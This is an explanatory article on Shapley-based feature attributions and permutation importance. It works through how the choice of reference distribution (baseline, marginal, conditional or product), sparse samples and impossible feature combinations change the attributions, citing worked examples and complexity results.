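# Feature attributions and the choice of data distribution: training sample, true population and impossible inputs

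## What does a feature attribution compute, and where does a distribution enter?

A feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output among its inputs, called features, by assigning a number to each one. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a risk score of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the average applicant. An attribution could assign 0.4 of this 0.5 difference to the debts, 0.2 to the income and −0.1 to the age. Lenders use such numbers to give reasons for refusing a loan, and researchers sometimes read them as findings about the world.

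The usual attribution method for tabular data is based on the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Applying the rule to a model requires deciding what the model's output would be if some features were unknown, which normally involves a probability distribution over inputs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this decision is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

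### Population, sample, model and best predictor

The data come from the population distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of features X and outcome Y. No one can observe this distribution directly, and an analyst has only a sample of n rows from it. The empirical distribution gives each of those rows probability 1/n and everything else probability zero. A training procedure turns the sample into the model f, a function that returns a number for any combination of feature values, whether or not anyone with those values could exist. The predictor with the lowest expected squared error is E[Y | X], the average outcome among all members of the population who share the features X. The model f approximates this predictor, well or badly.

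A good model trained on a large sample agrees with E[Y | X] nearly everywhere that anyone checks, but it also returns values for inputs that never occur, where E[Y | X] is undefined. Suppose two features each take the value 0 or 1 and are always equal, so that only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, each half the time, and the outcome is their common value. Then E[Y | X] is 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,1), and undefined at (1,0), because no one in the population has those values. The models f = x1, f = x2 and f = x1·x2 all match E[Y | X] on every row that a sample from this population could contain, but at (1,0) the first returns 1 and the other two return 0. No amount of data from this population can favour one of the three, but a method that evaluates them at (1,0) can give them different attributions.

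### Removing a feature

The natural way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it and see how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found this mechanism in 26 published explanation methods. But most models cannot run with an input missing. A model f that takes income, debts and age has no output for income and debts alone. So the method needs a second function that accepts any subset S of the features and equals f when S includes all of them. In Shapley methods this is the value function v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known.

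Most methods compute v(S) by keeping the known features at their actual values x_S, replacing the rest, and evaluating f, averaging the results if there are many possible replacements. The replacements come from the reference distribution, which has all its weight on one point if a single fixed replacement is used. Some methods avoid replacement. In 2009, for example, Erik Štrumbelj and colleagues trained a separate model for every subset of features. But the attributions then describe all of these models rather than f, and 20 features require about a million models.

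### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work. To settle what employee i deserves, look at how much the profit rises when i joins each possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

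Here d is the number of employees, |S| is the size of the group, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. Suppose the d employees arrive in random order, with every order equally likely. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the people in S have already arrived when i arrives. So φ_i is i's average contribution over all orders of arrival. For a model, features take the place of employees, and a feature arrives when its value becomes known.

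With two features there are only two orders, each with weight 1/2:

φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ_2 = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1})]

The first half of φ_1 is what feature 1 adds when it comes first, and the second half is what it adds when feature 2 is already known. Adding the two lines cancels the middle terms and leaves v({1,2}) − v(∅), the output with both features known minus the output with neither known.

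The distribution enters the formula only through v, so two analysts with the same model, input and formula can get different attributions if they use different distributions to define v.

### Four value functions

The simplest choice is one fixed set of replacement values, a baseline x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

This takes one evaluation of the model per subset. But someone has to choose the baseline x′, and zero is seldom neutral. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, the gender feature gets an attribution of 0 under one numerical coding of male and female and −10 under the reverse coding, for the same person and an equivalent model.

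The marginal value function averages over many replacements:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Sampling from the marginal distribution means drawing X_rest without regard to x_S. In practice, the analyst fills in the missing features with values from one row of data, evaluates f, repeats this for the other rows and averages the results. Because each set of replacements comes from a single row, its values are consistent with one another, but they may not be consistent with the known values.

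The conditional value function makes them fit:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Now only members of the population who share the known values count. The drawback is that the analyst needs a conditional distribution for every subset S, and normally has to estimate it.

The last option draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution, for example the income from one row and the age from another. This means sampling from the product of the single-feature distributions. It is the same as the marginal version when one feature is missing, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the two can differ when two or more are missing. Their example is the toy population above with the model f = x1·x2. When both features are missing, drawing whole rows gives an average output of 0.5. Drawing the features separately produces all four combinations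 with probability 1/4 each, and only (1,1) returns 1, so the average drops to 0.25. The attributions add up to f(x) minus this average, so the two methods give different attributions.

Carrying the calculation through for the input (1,1) gives the following.

| Source of the replacements | Nothing known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known | Attribution to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
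| Fixed baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Product of single-feature distributions | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |

The marginal value of 1/2 with x1 known is the average of f(1,1) = 1 and f(1,0) = 0, although (1,0) does not occur in the population. The conditional calculation does not use that point, but both methods still give each feature a Shapley value of 1/4. Sarpong and Commey write that marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent, and that they otherwise yield different Shapley values. The second claim is slightly too strong, because in this symmetrical case the features are dependent and the Shapley values are the same. The values do differ for the model f = x1. Marginal replacement then gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2, while conditional replacement gives 1/4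 to each, because knowing either feature determines the other, so whichever comes first receives the whole gain.

When the features are independent, the three versions that draw from the population coincide, because knowing x_S doesn't change the distribution of the other features. If they are dependent, the versions can differ, and researchers have argued for years about which one is right.

When a paper reports "SHAP values" without further detail, the reader cannot tell whether they are conditional or marginal. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known Shapley method for models, in 2017. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional expectation but, because that is hard to compute, suggested the marginal one as a practical substitute, which became the default in the software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation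 Models* (2026) follows Lundberg and Lee in using the conditional version and calls it standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites the same 2017 paper for the marginal version and calls that the most common. Marginal attributions are also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional ones "observational" or "on-manifold". Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, use "joint-marginal" for the product version, while Covert, Lundberg and Lee use "joint marginal distribution" for the ordinary marginal one.

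All the expectations above could be taken over the population or a sample. Only the sample is available, so in practice the reference distribution is usually the training rows or a subset of them. For instance, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used 100 background rows for each of their sampling-based versions.

### What the axioms cover

The case for the Shapley value rests on a theorem that it is the only rule satisfying four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the value of v when all features are known minus its value when none are. Linearity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that add the same amount to every subset containing neither. The fourth axiom requires a feature that adds nothing to any subset to get zero.

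These requirements are all statements about v, but people who explain models want statements about f. They turn the last requirement into the dummy axiom, which says that a feature the model never uses gets an attribution of zero. This does not follow, because f and v are different functions and, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, a property of f need not carry over to v. In the earlier example, the model f = x1 never uses x2, yet x2 gets 1/4 under the conditional value function because learning x2 reveals x1. This does not contradict the theorem, since its premise is false for this v.

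Symmetry can fail even with independent features. Sundararajan and Najmi take f = x1 + x2, where each feature is 1 or 2, and explain the input (2,2). Suppose x1 is 2 in nine cases out of ten and x2 is 2 in one case out of ten. The averages are 1.9 and 1.1, so the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, whether the replacement is marginal or conditional. These are sensible measures of how far each value lies from its average, but they differ for two features that the model treats identically.

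Their example of linearity failing is less convincing, because it uses different sets of features for different models. The input is x = 5, y = 5, a very rare combination in a population otherwise split between (1,1) and (1,2), and the two models are y² and x. They compute the attribution for y² with y as the only feature, so y gets 22.5, and the attribution for x with x as the only feature, so y gets 0. For the sum of the two models, y gets 13.25 rather than 22.5. But a conditional expectation is linear in f, so linearity holds if both features are included in all three calculations. Then y gets 11.25 from the first model, 2 from the second and 13.25 from the sum. The example does show that a conditional attribution depends on which features the analyst includes as players, even those the model ignores. This matters for anyone who explains the trees of an ensemble one at a time, each with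 its own features.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that attributions with a fixed baseline do satisfy the axioms as statements about f, where symmetry applies if the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Marginal attributions are averages of baseline attributions over the reference distribution, so they keep linearity and the dummy axiom. Every version satisfies efficiency in the sense that the attributions add up to f(x) − v(∅), though v(∅) differs between versions.

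### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Two older tools use the same replacement step without the Shapley formula. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, trace both to papers of 2001. Leo Breiman's permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when one feature's column is shuffled. For the population it reads

PI_j = E[L(Y, f(X′_j, X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

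where L is the loss, such as the squared error, and X′_j is a fresh draw from feature j's own distribution, independent of everything else. The result is a score for the model as a whole, and unlike a Shapley attribution of a single prediction it needs the outcome Y. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the first error by the second instead of subtracting, so that a value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature.

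In the toy population, with squared error, the model f = x1 gives x1 an importance of 1/2 and x2 an importance of 0, while the model f = x1·x2 gives each feature 1/4. Both models predict every member of the population without error, so all of the increase in error comes from shuffled rows such as (0,1), which do not occur in the population. The example shows how permutation methods can be highly misleading when features depend on one another, as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou warn.

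Partial dependence, from Jerome Friedman, is the average prediction when feature j takes the value t for everybody and all else stays as it was:

PD_j(t) = E[f(t, X_rest)]

An analyst estimates the partial dependence function PD_j(t) by setting column j to t in all n rows and averaging the n predictions, then plots the result against t. At t = x_j, the function equals the marginal v({j}). With two features, the marginal Shapley value of feature 1 is therefore ½ [PD_1(x1) − E f(X)] + ½ [f(x) − PD_2(x2)], so whatever distorts a partial dependence plot also distorts the attribution.

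### Impossible and unsampled combinations

A combination such as (1,0) in the toy population can be missing from a dataset either because it never occurs in the population or because the sample missed it. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019), which deals with artificial populations for traffic simulations, distinguishes three nested sets. The smallest contains the combinations that appear in a survey. The next is the support of the population distribution, which contains the combinations that occur in the population. The largest is the extended support, which contains every combination of values that can each occur singly.

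A four-year-old with a driving licence is impossible, although each value occurs on its own. Statisticians call such a combination a structural zero. An eighty-six-year-old who cycles to work is possible but unusual. A survey of a few thousand people will probably include none, which makes the combination unsampled, or a sampling zero. Garrido and colleagues add that modellers sometimes rule out a combination for convenience, such as income for children under 15, which is very unlikely but possible.

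Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, pooled South Korean travel surveys covering 1,066,319 people, with 13 attributes such as age band, household income and means of commuting. The categories allow about 197 million combinations, of which 264,005 occur in the data. The researchers treated the pooled data as a population and drew a 5% sample of 53,506 people. The sample contained 30,820 of the 264,005 combinations, or 11.67%. These covered 56.35% of the population, so more than four people in ten had a combination that the sample lacked. Because this "population" is itself survey data, some of the combinations the researchers have to count as impossible may only be missing from the records.

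That difficulty is general. An impossible combination has a count of zero in every sample. A combination with probability p has a count of zero in a sample of n with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 90% when p is a tenth of 1/n. Seeing a combination once proves that it can occur, but its absence only limits how common it is likely to be. *Missing data as data* applies the rule of three to the question of when absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Under this rule, if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 0 to 3/n. For a combination chosen in advance and absent from 53,506 people, the upper end is about 1 in 18,000, or some 2,800 people in a country of 50 million.

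Estimating how many possible values are missing from the sample runs into the same problem. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, note that without further assumptions nobody can estimate the size of a distribution's support to a given accuracy, because any number of values may each be so rare that the sample misses them all. The usual solution is to assume that every possible value has probability at least 1/k for some known k, but the sample cannot be used to check this assumption about the population. Wang (2026), in *Optimal Support Size Testing*, gives an algorithm that needs no such assumption and produces a lower bound on the number of possible values that is correct with probability at least 2/3, but an upper bound has to come from something other than the sample.

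The law rules out a four-year-old driver, and biology or the definitions of the variables rule out other combinations. A method that copies one person's age into another person's record will produce both impossible combinations and possible ones that were not sampled, and we can't tell them apart from the n rows alone.

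## What happens when the training sample stands in for the population?

A conditional attribution depends on averages over the members of the population who share the known values x_S. With only n rows to work from, the simplest substitute is the average output among the rows that share those values:

v(S) = Σ f(xⁱ) · 1[xⁱ_S = x_S] / Σ 1[xⁱ_S = x_S]

Here xⁱ is row i, both sums run over all n rows, and the indicator 1[·] is 1 for a row that matches the input on every feature in S and 0 otherwise. This is the conditional value function of the empirical distribution. It is close to the population's value when many rows match. But the Shapley formula needs v(S) for every subset S, and very few rows match an input on every feature in a large subset.

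### Matching rows one feature at a time

Sundararajan and Najmi turn this into a procedure. It puts the features in some order and averages f over all the rows. It then deletes every row that differs from the input on the first feature and averages f over the remaining rows. The change in the average is the first feature's contribution. The procedure repeats this step on the remaining rows for each later feature. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over all orders.

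*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) includes a six-row dataset that contains (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. For the model f = x1 and the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output over the dataset is 1/2. If x1 is fixed first, the three rows with x1 = 1 all have an output of 1, so x1 contributes 1/2 and x2 contributes nothing. If x2 is fixed first, the rows with x2 = 1 are (0,1) and the two copies of (1,1), and their average output is 2/3, so x2 contributes 1/6 and x1 contributes 1/3. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of 5/12 for x1 and 1/12 for x2.

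In this dataset, x2 gets some credit because the two features are correlated. With only six rows, that correlation could easily be an accident, so 1/12 may be a poor estimate of the credit x2 would get in the population. Whether x2 should get any credit at all is a separate dispute.

### When every value is unique

The procedure fails completely if each of the input's values is unique in the sample, which is normal for continuous measurements. Whichever feature comes first, its value matches only one row, the input itself. The average jumps from the overall mean to f(x) in one step, and the remaining features add nothing. Each of the d features comes first in 1/d of the orders, so each gets

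φ_i = [f(x) − mean] / d

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this holds for any model, including one that treats its features very differently.

For example, suppose there are five independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the model is f = 10·x1. The input has x1 = 0.9, so the output is 9, compared with a population mean of 5. Because the features are independent, learning the others doesn't change the distribution of x1. So v(S) is 9 if S includes x1 and 5 if it doesn't, and the population attributions are 4 for x1 and 0 for the other features. In a sample with the same mean, each of the five features gets 0.8.

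This happens because the features are perfectly dependent in the sample, even though they are uncorrelated in the population. For example, only one row has x2 = 0.4713, so under the empirical distribution anyone with that value must also have x1 = 0.9. The Shapley calculation is correct for this distribution, which gives every unsampled combination zero probability.

Collecting more data does not help. Two draws from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being equal, so a sample of ten million rows still gives each feature a fifth of the attribution. In practice people round their measurements, and the attributions then depend on how finely they round. For example, rounding the same heights to the nearest inch instead of the nearest millimetre can change the attributions.

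Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a similar case in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They drew three independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and explained f = 10·x1 − 10·x2 at the input (3, −3, 10). The value of x3 is extreme, but the model doesn't use it. Row matching still gave x3 as much credit as each of the other two features. Yeh and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained on the same rows to predict v(S) learns the same averages, so replacing row matching with a trained model doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

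### How quickly the matches run out

If features take only a few values, the sample attributions converge to the population ones, but this can require an enormous number of rows. In a sample of 1,000 rows with independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, every feature revealed removes about half of the remaining rows, so about 1000/2^k rows match the input on k features.

| Features known | Other rows expected to match |
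|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.03 |

The Shapley formula does not give less weight to the badly estimated averages. A feature is equally likely to be added at any position in the order, so with 20 features, half of the weight in each attribution falls on steps where ten or more other features are already known. At those steps, usually at most one other row in the training sample matches the input on the known features.

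This causes a bias as well as noise, because the input always matches itself. Take the model f = x1 and an input with x1 = 1. In the population, v(S) is 1/2 until x1 is revealed, so x1 gets the whole difference of 1/2. In the sample, suppose M other rows match the input on a set S that leaves out x1. About half of them have x1 = 1, and so does the input, so the expected average is

(1 + M/2) / (1 + M)

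This is close to 1/2 if M is large, but equals 1 if M is zero. As the number of matches falls, v(S) therefore approaches f(x) before x1 is revealed, and the features that happened to come earlier get the credit.

Averaging over all the positions in which x1 can arrive gives its expected share of the credit. With 1,000 rows and 10 features, x1 gets about 91%, and the nine unused features share the rest. With 20 features, x1 gets only about 49%, and the 19 unused features share more than half of the credit. Raising x1's share to 95% with 20 features takes about a million rows. Each additional binary feature doubles the rows needed to keep the same number of complete matches.

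### Unused features and the diabetes data

Sundararajan and Najmi also use their linearity example, described earlier, to show that a feature can get credit when the model doesn't use it. In their table of possible inputs, x = 5 and y = 5 occur only in the input (5,5), so for the model f = y², x gets 11.25 at that input, as much as y.

How bad this is depends on whether the table describes the whole population or a sample. If it describes the population, 11.25 is the correct conditional attribution, since everyone with x = 5 also has y = 5. If it is a sample with one row at (5,5), the population might also contain people with x = 5 and y = 1. If x and y are independent in the population, the correct attribution to x is zero, but the sample still gives 11.25.

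Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two trees, each of depth two. If the calculations are exact, linearity can fail only when the features or the rows change between trees, so sparsity isn't the cause.

The two trees were part of a study on real data. The dataset covers 442 diabetes patients and has ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. The outcome is disease progression a year later. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one of the blood measurements, and explained 35% of the variance. They then computed attributions for 20 inputs.

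Row matching gave credit to the seven features with zero coefficients, while a fixed baseline gave them none. This result alone doesn't show how much of the credit came from sampling error. Medical measurements tend to be correlated, so an unused feature could receive conditional credit even if the researchers knew the population perfectly.

Their argument about noise is more convincing. If the analyst adds a tiny random number to every value in the data, all values become unique, and all ten features get identical attributions. Before the noise is added, the attributions to body mass index vary much more from patient to patient than those to sex. Noise of this size would hardly change the model's predictions or any correlation in the population, so a sensible estimate of the population attributions should hardly change either.

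### Loosening the match

One remedy is to accept rows that are close to the input instead of requiring an exact match. For someone 5.879 feet tall, Chen and colleagues suggest using everyone within 0.025 feet of that height. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on the diabetes data, counting two patients as close on a feature if they differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and then by less than 0.2. The two settings gave visibly different attributions, for instance to one of the unused blood measurements, and they found no clear way to decide how much to smooth.

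A rough calculation shows the problem with both narrow and wide tolerances. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and the input is average on all of them. A tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations keeps about 8% of patients for each feature. Of 442 patients, about 35 are close to the input on one feature, three on two features, and probably nobody on three. Doubling the tolerance keeps about 16% for each feature, which leaves about 70 patients on one feature, 11 on two and two on three. A tolerance wide enough for ten features would treat very different patients as the same.

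Widening the tolerance until all rows count as close has different effects in different methods. If the analyst averages the rows' own predictions, as Sundararajan and Najmi do, every v(S) equals the overall mean and every attribution is zero. Other methods first insert the input's known values into the nearby rows. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that, when all rows count as similar, this version becomes the one that assumes independence, and so gives a marginal attribution. The tolerance therefore affects the amount of noise and also moves the estimate towards a different quantity.

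Some researchers use observed rows on purpose. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, propose cohort Shapley, which averages the predictions of all subjects similar to the input on the known features. If "similar" means "identical", this is the same as Sundararajan and Najmi's procedure. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) uses that definition. For continuous features, Mase and colleagues let subject experts decide how close two values must be to count as similar. In their example with 1,045 Titanic passengers, they required an exact match on sex, ticket class and numbers of relatives aboard, but allowed age and fare to differ by up to a tenth of each variable's range.

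They accept that some cohorts will be very small and their averages "potentially poorly determined", but argue that evaluating the model on invented combinations of feature values is worse. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe how predictions differ among the people in the dataset, since the sample is then the whole group of interest. Equal credit for five unique values is even correct for this purpose, because any one of them is enough to identify the person. It is an error only if someone reads it as a claim about the population or about how the model uses its features.

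Confidence intervals may not reveal that error. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) compute them with the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the observed rows random weights and recalculates the attributions. But if the input is the only row in its cohort, the cohort's average is f(x) whatever the weight, so in the example with five continuous features, only the overall mean would vary. With a large sample, all five intervals would be narrow and centred near 0.8, and none would contain the population value.

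### The cost of an exact answer

Even if the goal is only to explain the sample, exact conditional Shapley values can take a very long time to compute. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any of those problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind, and most experts believe there is none.

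The easiest case is a product distribution, under which all features are independent. For this case, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the mean of f, up to a polynomial factor. One direction is simple because the attributions add up to f(x) minus the mean, so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the mean.

For the other direction they use a neat trick. With binary features, take each feature in turn and, with probability z/(1+z), fix it at the input's value. Otherwise, draw it from its own distribution. The mean of f under this altered distribution is a mixture of all the v(S):

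(1+z)^d · E_z[f] = Σ_k z^k · V_k

where V_k is the sum of v(S) over all subsets of size k. The right-hand side is a polynomial in z with d + 1 unknown coefficients. Computing the mean for d + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to solve for all of them. Doing this once with feature i fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0 gives everything needed for φ_i, without going through the 2^d subsets one by one. The proof then extends to features with more than two values.

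When the features are independent, how hard it is to compute Shapley values depends on the model. The mean prediction is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, so the Shapley values are too. Both are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units.

Dependence between features makes Shapley values hard to compute even for trivial models. In a naive Bayes distribution, which is about the simplest that allows dependence, one variable influences all the others, and these are independent of each other once its value is known. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider the model that just returns this one variable. The model's mean and any single v(S) are easy to compute, but deciding whether the variable's Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. They prove this by choosing the probabilities so that the answer also determines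 whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values under the empirical distribution is #P-hard, even for models that return a single feature. Only n combinations have positive probability, so computing the mean of any f takes one pass through the data, as does computing each v(S). But there are 2^d subsets. Different subsets S leave different groups of matching rows, and the calculation has to account for how often each group turns up. The researchers show that this is equivalent to computing the probability that a certain kind of logical formula is true, which was already known to be #P-hard.

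The hardness result also applies to TreeSHAP, a popular fast algorithm for tree models. Its developers originally presented it as computing the conditional expectation exactly in polynomial time. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows in each, without adjusting for what is already known. For the six-row dataset and the model f = x1, knowing x2 = 1 should raise the average to 2/3, but TreeSHAP still weights the two branches equally and returns 1/2. So x2 gets 0 instead of 1/12, and x1 gets 1/2 instead of 5/12. These are not the conditional attributions on the sample, though some users may prefer them. No correction can make the algorithm both exact and fast for every dataset unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

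*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to marginal and fixed-baseline attributions. The summary below combines its results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Distribution | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Independent features | Polynomial | Polynomial |
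| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Rows of a sample | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Logistic regression, sigmoid networks | Independent features | #P-hard | #P-hard |

For linear models and sums of trees, then, conditional attributions are hard to compute on the same rows for which marginal attributions are easy. Marzouk and colleagues find that for tree ensembles that classify by voting, even marginal attributions are NP-hard to compute on a sample.

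These results concern exact answers for large numbers of features. With 15 features there are only 32,768 subsets, and a computer can go through them all. With more, the analyst can run Sundararajan and Najmi's procedure on a few thousand random orders and average the results. In the 2023 paper, Mase and colleagues point out that the accuracy of this average depends on how much a feature's contribution varies between orders, not on the number of subsets. So #P-hardness is often less of a practical obstacle than it sounds. But random orders only approximate the sample's attributions. In the example with five continuous features, more orders bring each result closer to 0.8, but the population values are 4 and 0.

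### Marginal attributions from the same rows

Marginal attributions don't have this problem, because they don't need matching rows. All n rows contribute to every v(S), whether one feature is known or nineteen. Chen and colleagues note that the estimate of v(S) is unbiased if the rows are independent draws from the population, and its standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for every subset.

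In the example with five continuous features, the marginal method attributes the whole difference from the sample mean to x1 and nothing to the other features. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, it gave the unused x3 little credit even with only ten rows. The method is reliable in this way and needs less computation, which helps explain why marginal attributions are so common in software. However, most of the n inputs on which it evaluates f combine feature values from two people, and some of those combinations may be impossible.

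## What happens when the model is queried on combinations that cannot occur?

To compute a marginal attribution or a permutation importance, the analyst copies values from one row into another. If the features depend on each other, some of the resulting rows describe people who could not exist. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Mase and colleagues give examples of people who graduate from high school before they are born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose average blood oxygen level is below their minimum. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, measuring the importance of pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

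Other constraints come from the way analysts encode the data. A one-hot code gives each possible value of a category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Suppose a third of the cars in a dataset are red, a third blue and a third green. Shuffling only the "red" column gives 2/9 of the rows two colours and leaves 2/9 with none, so 4/9 of the rows are impossible. Drawing all three columns independently raises this to 5/9. The analyst can avoid the problem by shuffling the three columns together as one feature, but the new colour may still be impossible for that car, for example if the manufacturer sold it only in blue.

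Features computed from other features have the same problem. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from gamma-ray astronomy, where a feature called DENS is the logarithm of an image's size divided by the product of its width and length. Size, width and length determine DENS, so shuffling the DENS column makes nearly every row impossible. The model still returns a number for each of these rows, which goes into the average.

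### Three models that agree on everyone

The toy population from earlier shows how much these numbers can matter. One toss of a fair coin sets both features to 0 or both to 1, so the models x1, x2 and x1·x2 give the same output for everyone in it, but they get different marginal attributions at (1,1).

| Model | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
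|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum work out the case f = x1. They prefer the marginal answer because changing the second input never changes this model's output.

A little algebra shows where the differences in the table come from. Take any model that returns 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), and call its output a at (1,0) and b at (0,1). With x1 known, the marginal value function averages f(1,0) and f(1,1), so v({1}) = (1 + a)/2. Similarly, v({2}) = (1 + b)/2, while v(∅) = 1/2 and v({1,2}) = 1. The marginal attributions at (1,1) are therefore

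φ_1 = 1/4 + (a − b)/4

φ_2 = 1/4 − (a − b)/4

Two such models can get different attributions only if they differ in a or b, their outputs for the two combinations that no training row has. With a = 9 and b = 1, the attributions are 2.25 and −1.75, even though the model's output for every real person is correct and is either 0 or 1.

The data don't determine a and b, so other details of the training procedure do. Suppose the analyst fits f = c·x1 + (1 − c)·x2, which predicts the outcome perfectly for any c. Then the attribution to x1 is c/2. A ridge penalty, which adds up the squared coefficients, is smallest at c = 1/2 and so leads to equal attributions. A lasso penalty adds up their absolute values, and the total is 1 for every c between 0 and 1, so the choice of c may depend on the order of the columns. Mase and colleagues (2019) likewise warn that a model may use two highly correlated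 features very unequally, which makes it unpredictable which one will seem important.

A marginal attribution of (0.5, 0) correctly describes the function x1, but it is not evidence that x1 matters more than x2 in the population. Mase and colleagues note that someone can also deliberately design a model's behaviour away from the data to make its attributions look harmless.

### Why flexible models overrate correlated features

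Real features are seldom exactly equal, but strong correlations are common. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou studied what these do to permutation importance. For a linear model fitted by least squares, they show that shuffling feature j raises the total squared error by an average of

2 β_j² Σ (x_ij − x̄_j)²

where β_j is the fitted coefficient, x̄_j is the feature's mean and the sum runs over the rows. The correlation with other features does not appear in this formula. The linear model also has to predict outcomes for strange rows, but its predictions there follow from coefficients that the real rows determine. This protection disappears when features are perfectly correlated, as in the coin example, because the data then leave the coefficients open.

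To test more flexible models, the researchers generated data from a known formula with ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. The features were independent except x1 and x2, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. The researchers trained a linear regression, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) on 2,000 rows. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and repeated the experiment 50 times.

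All three models produced the ranking that the coefficients imply when the features were independent. When the correlation was 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. Both models also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient. In another version, the researchers lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

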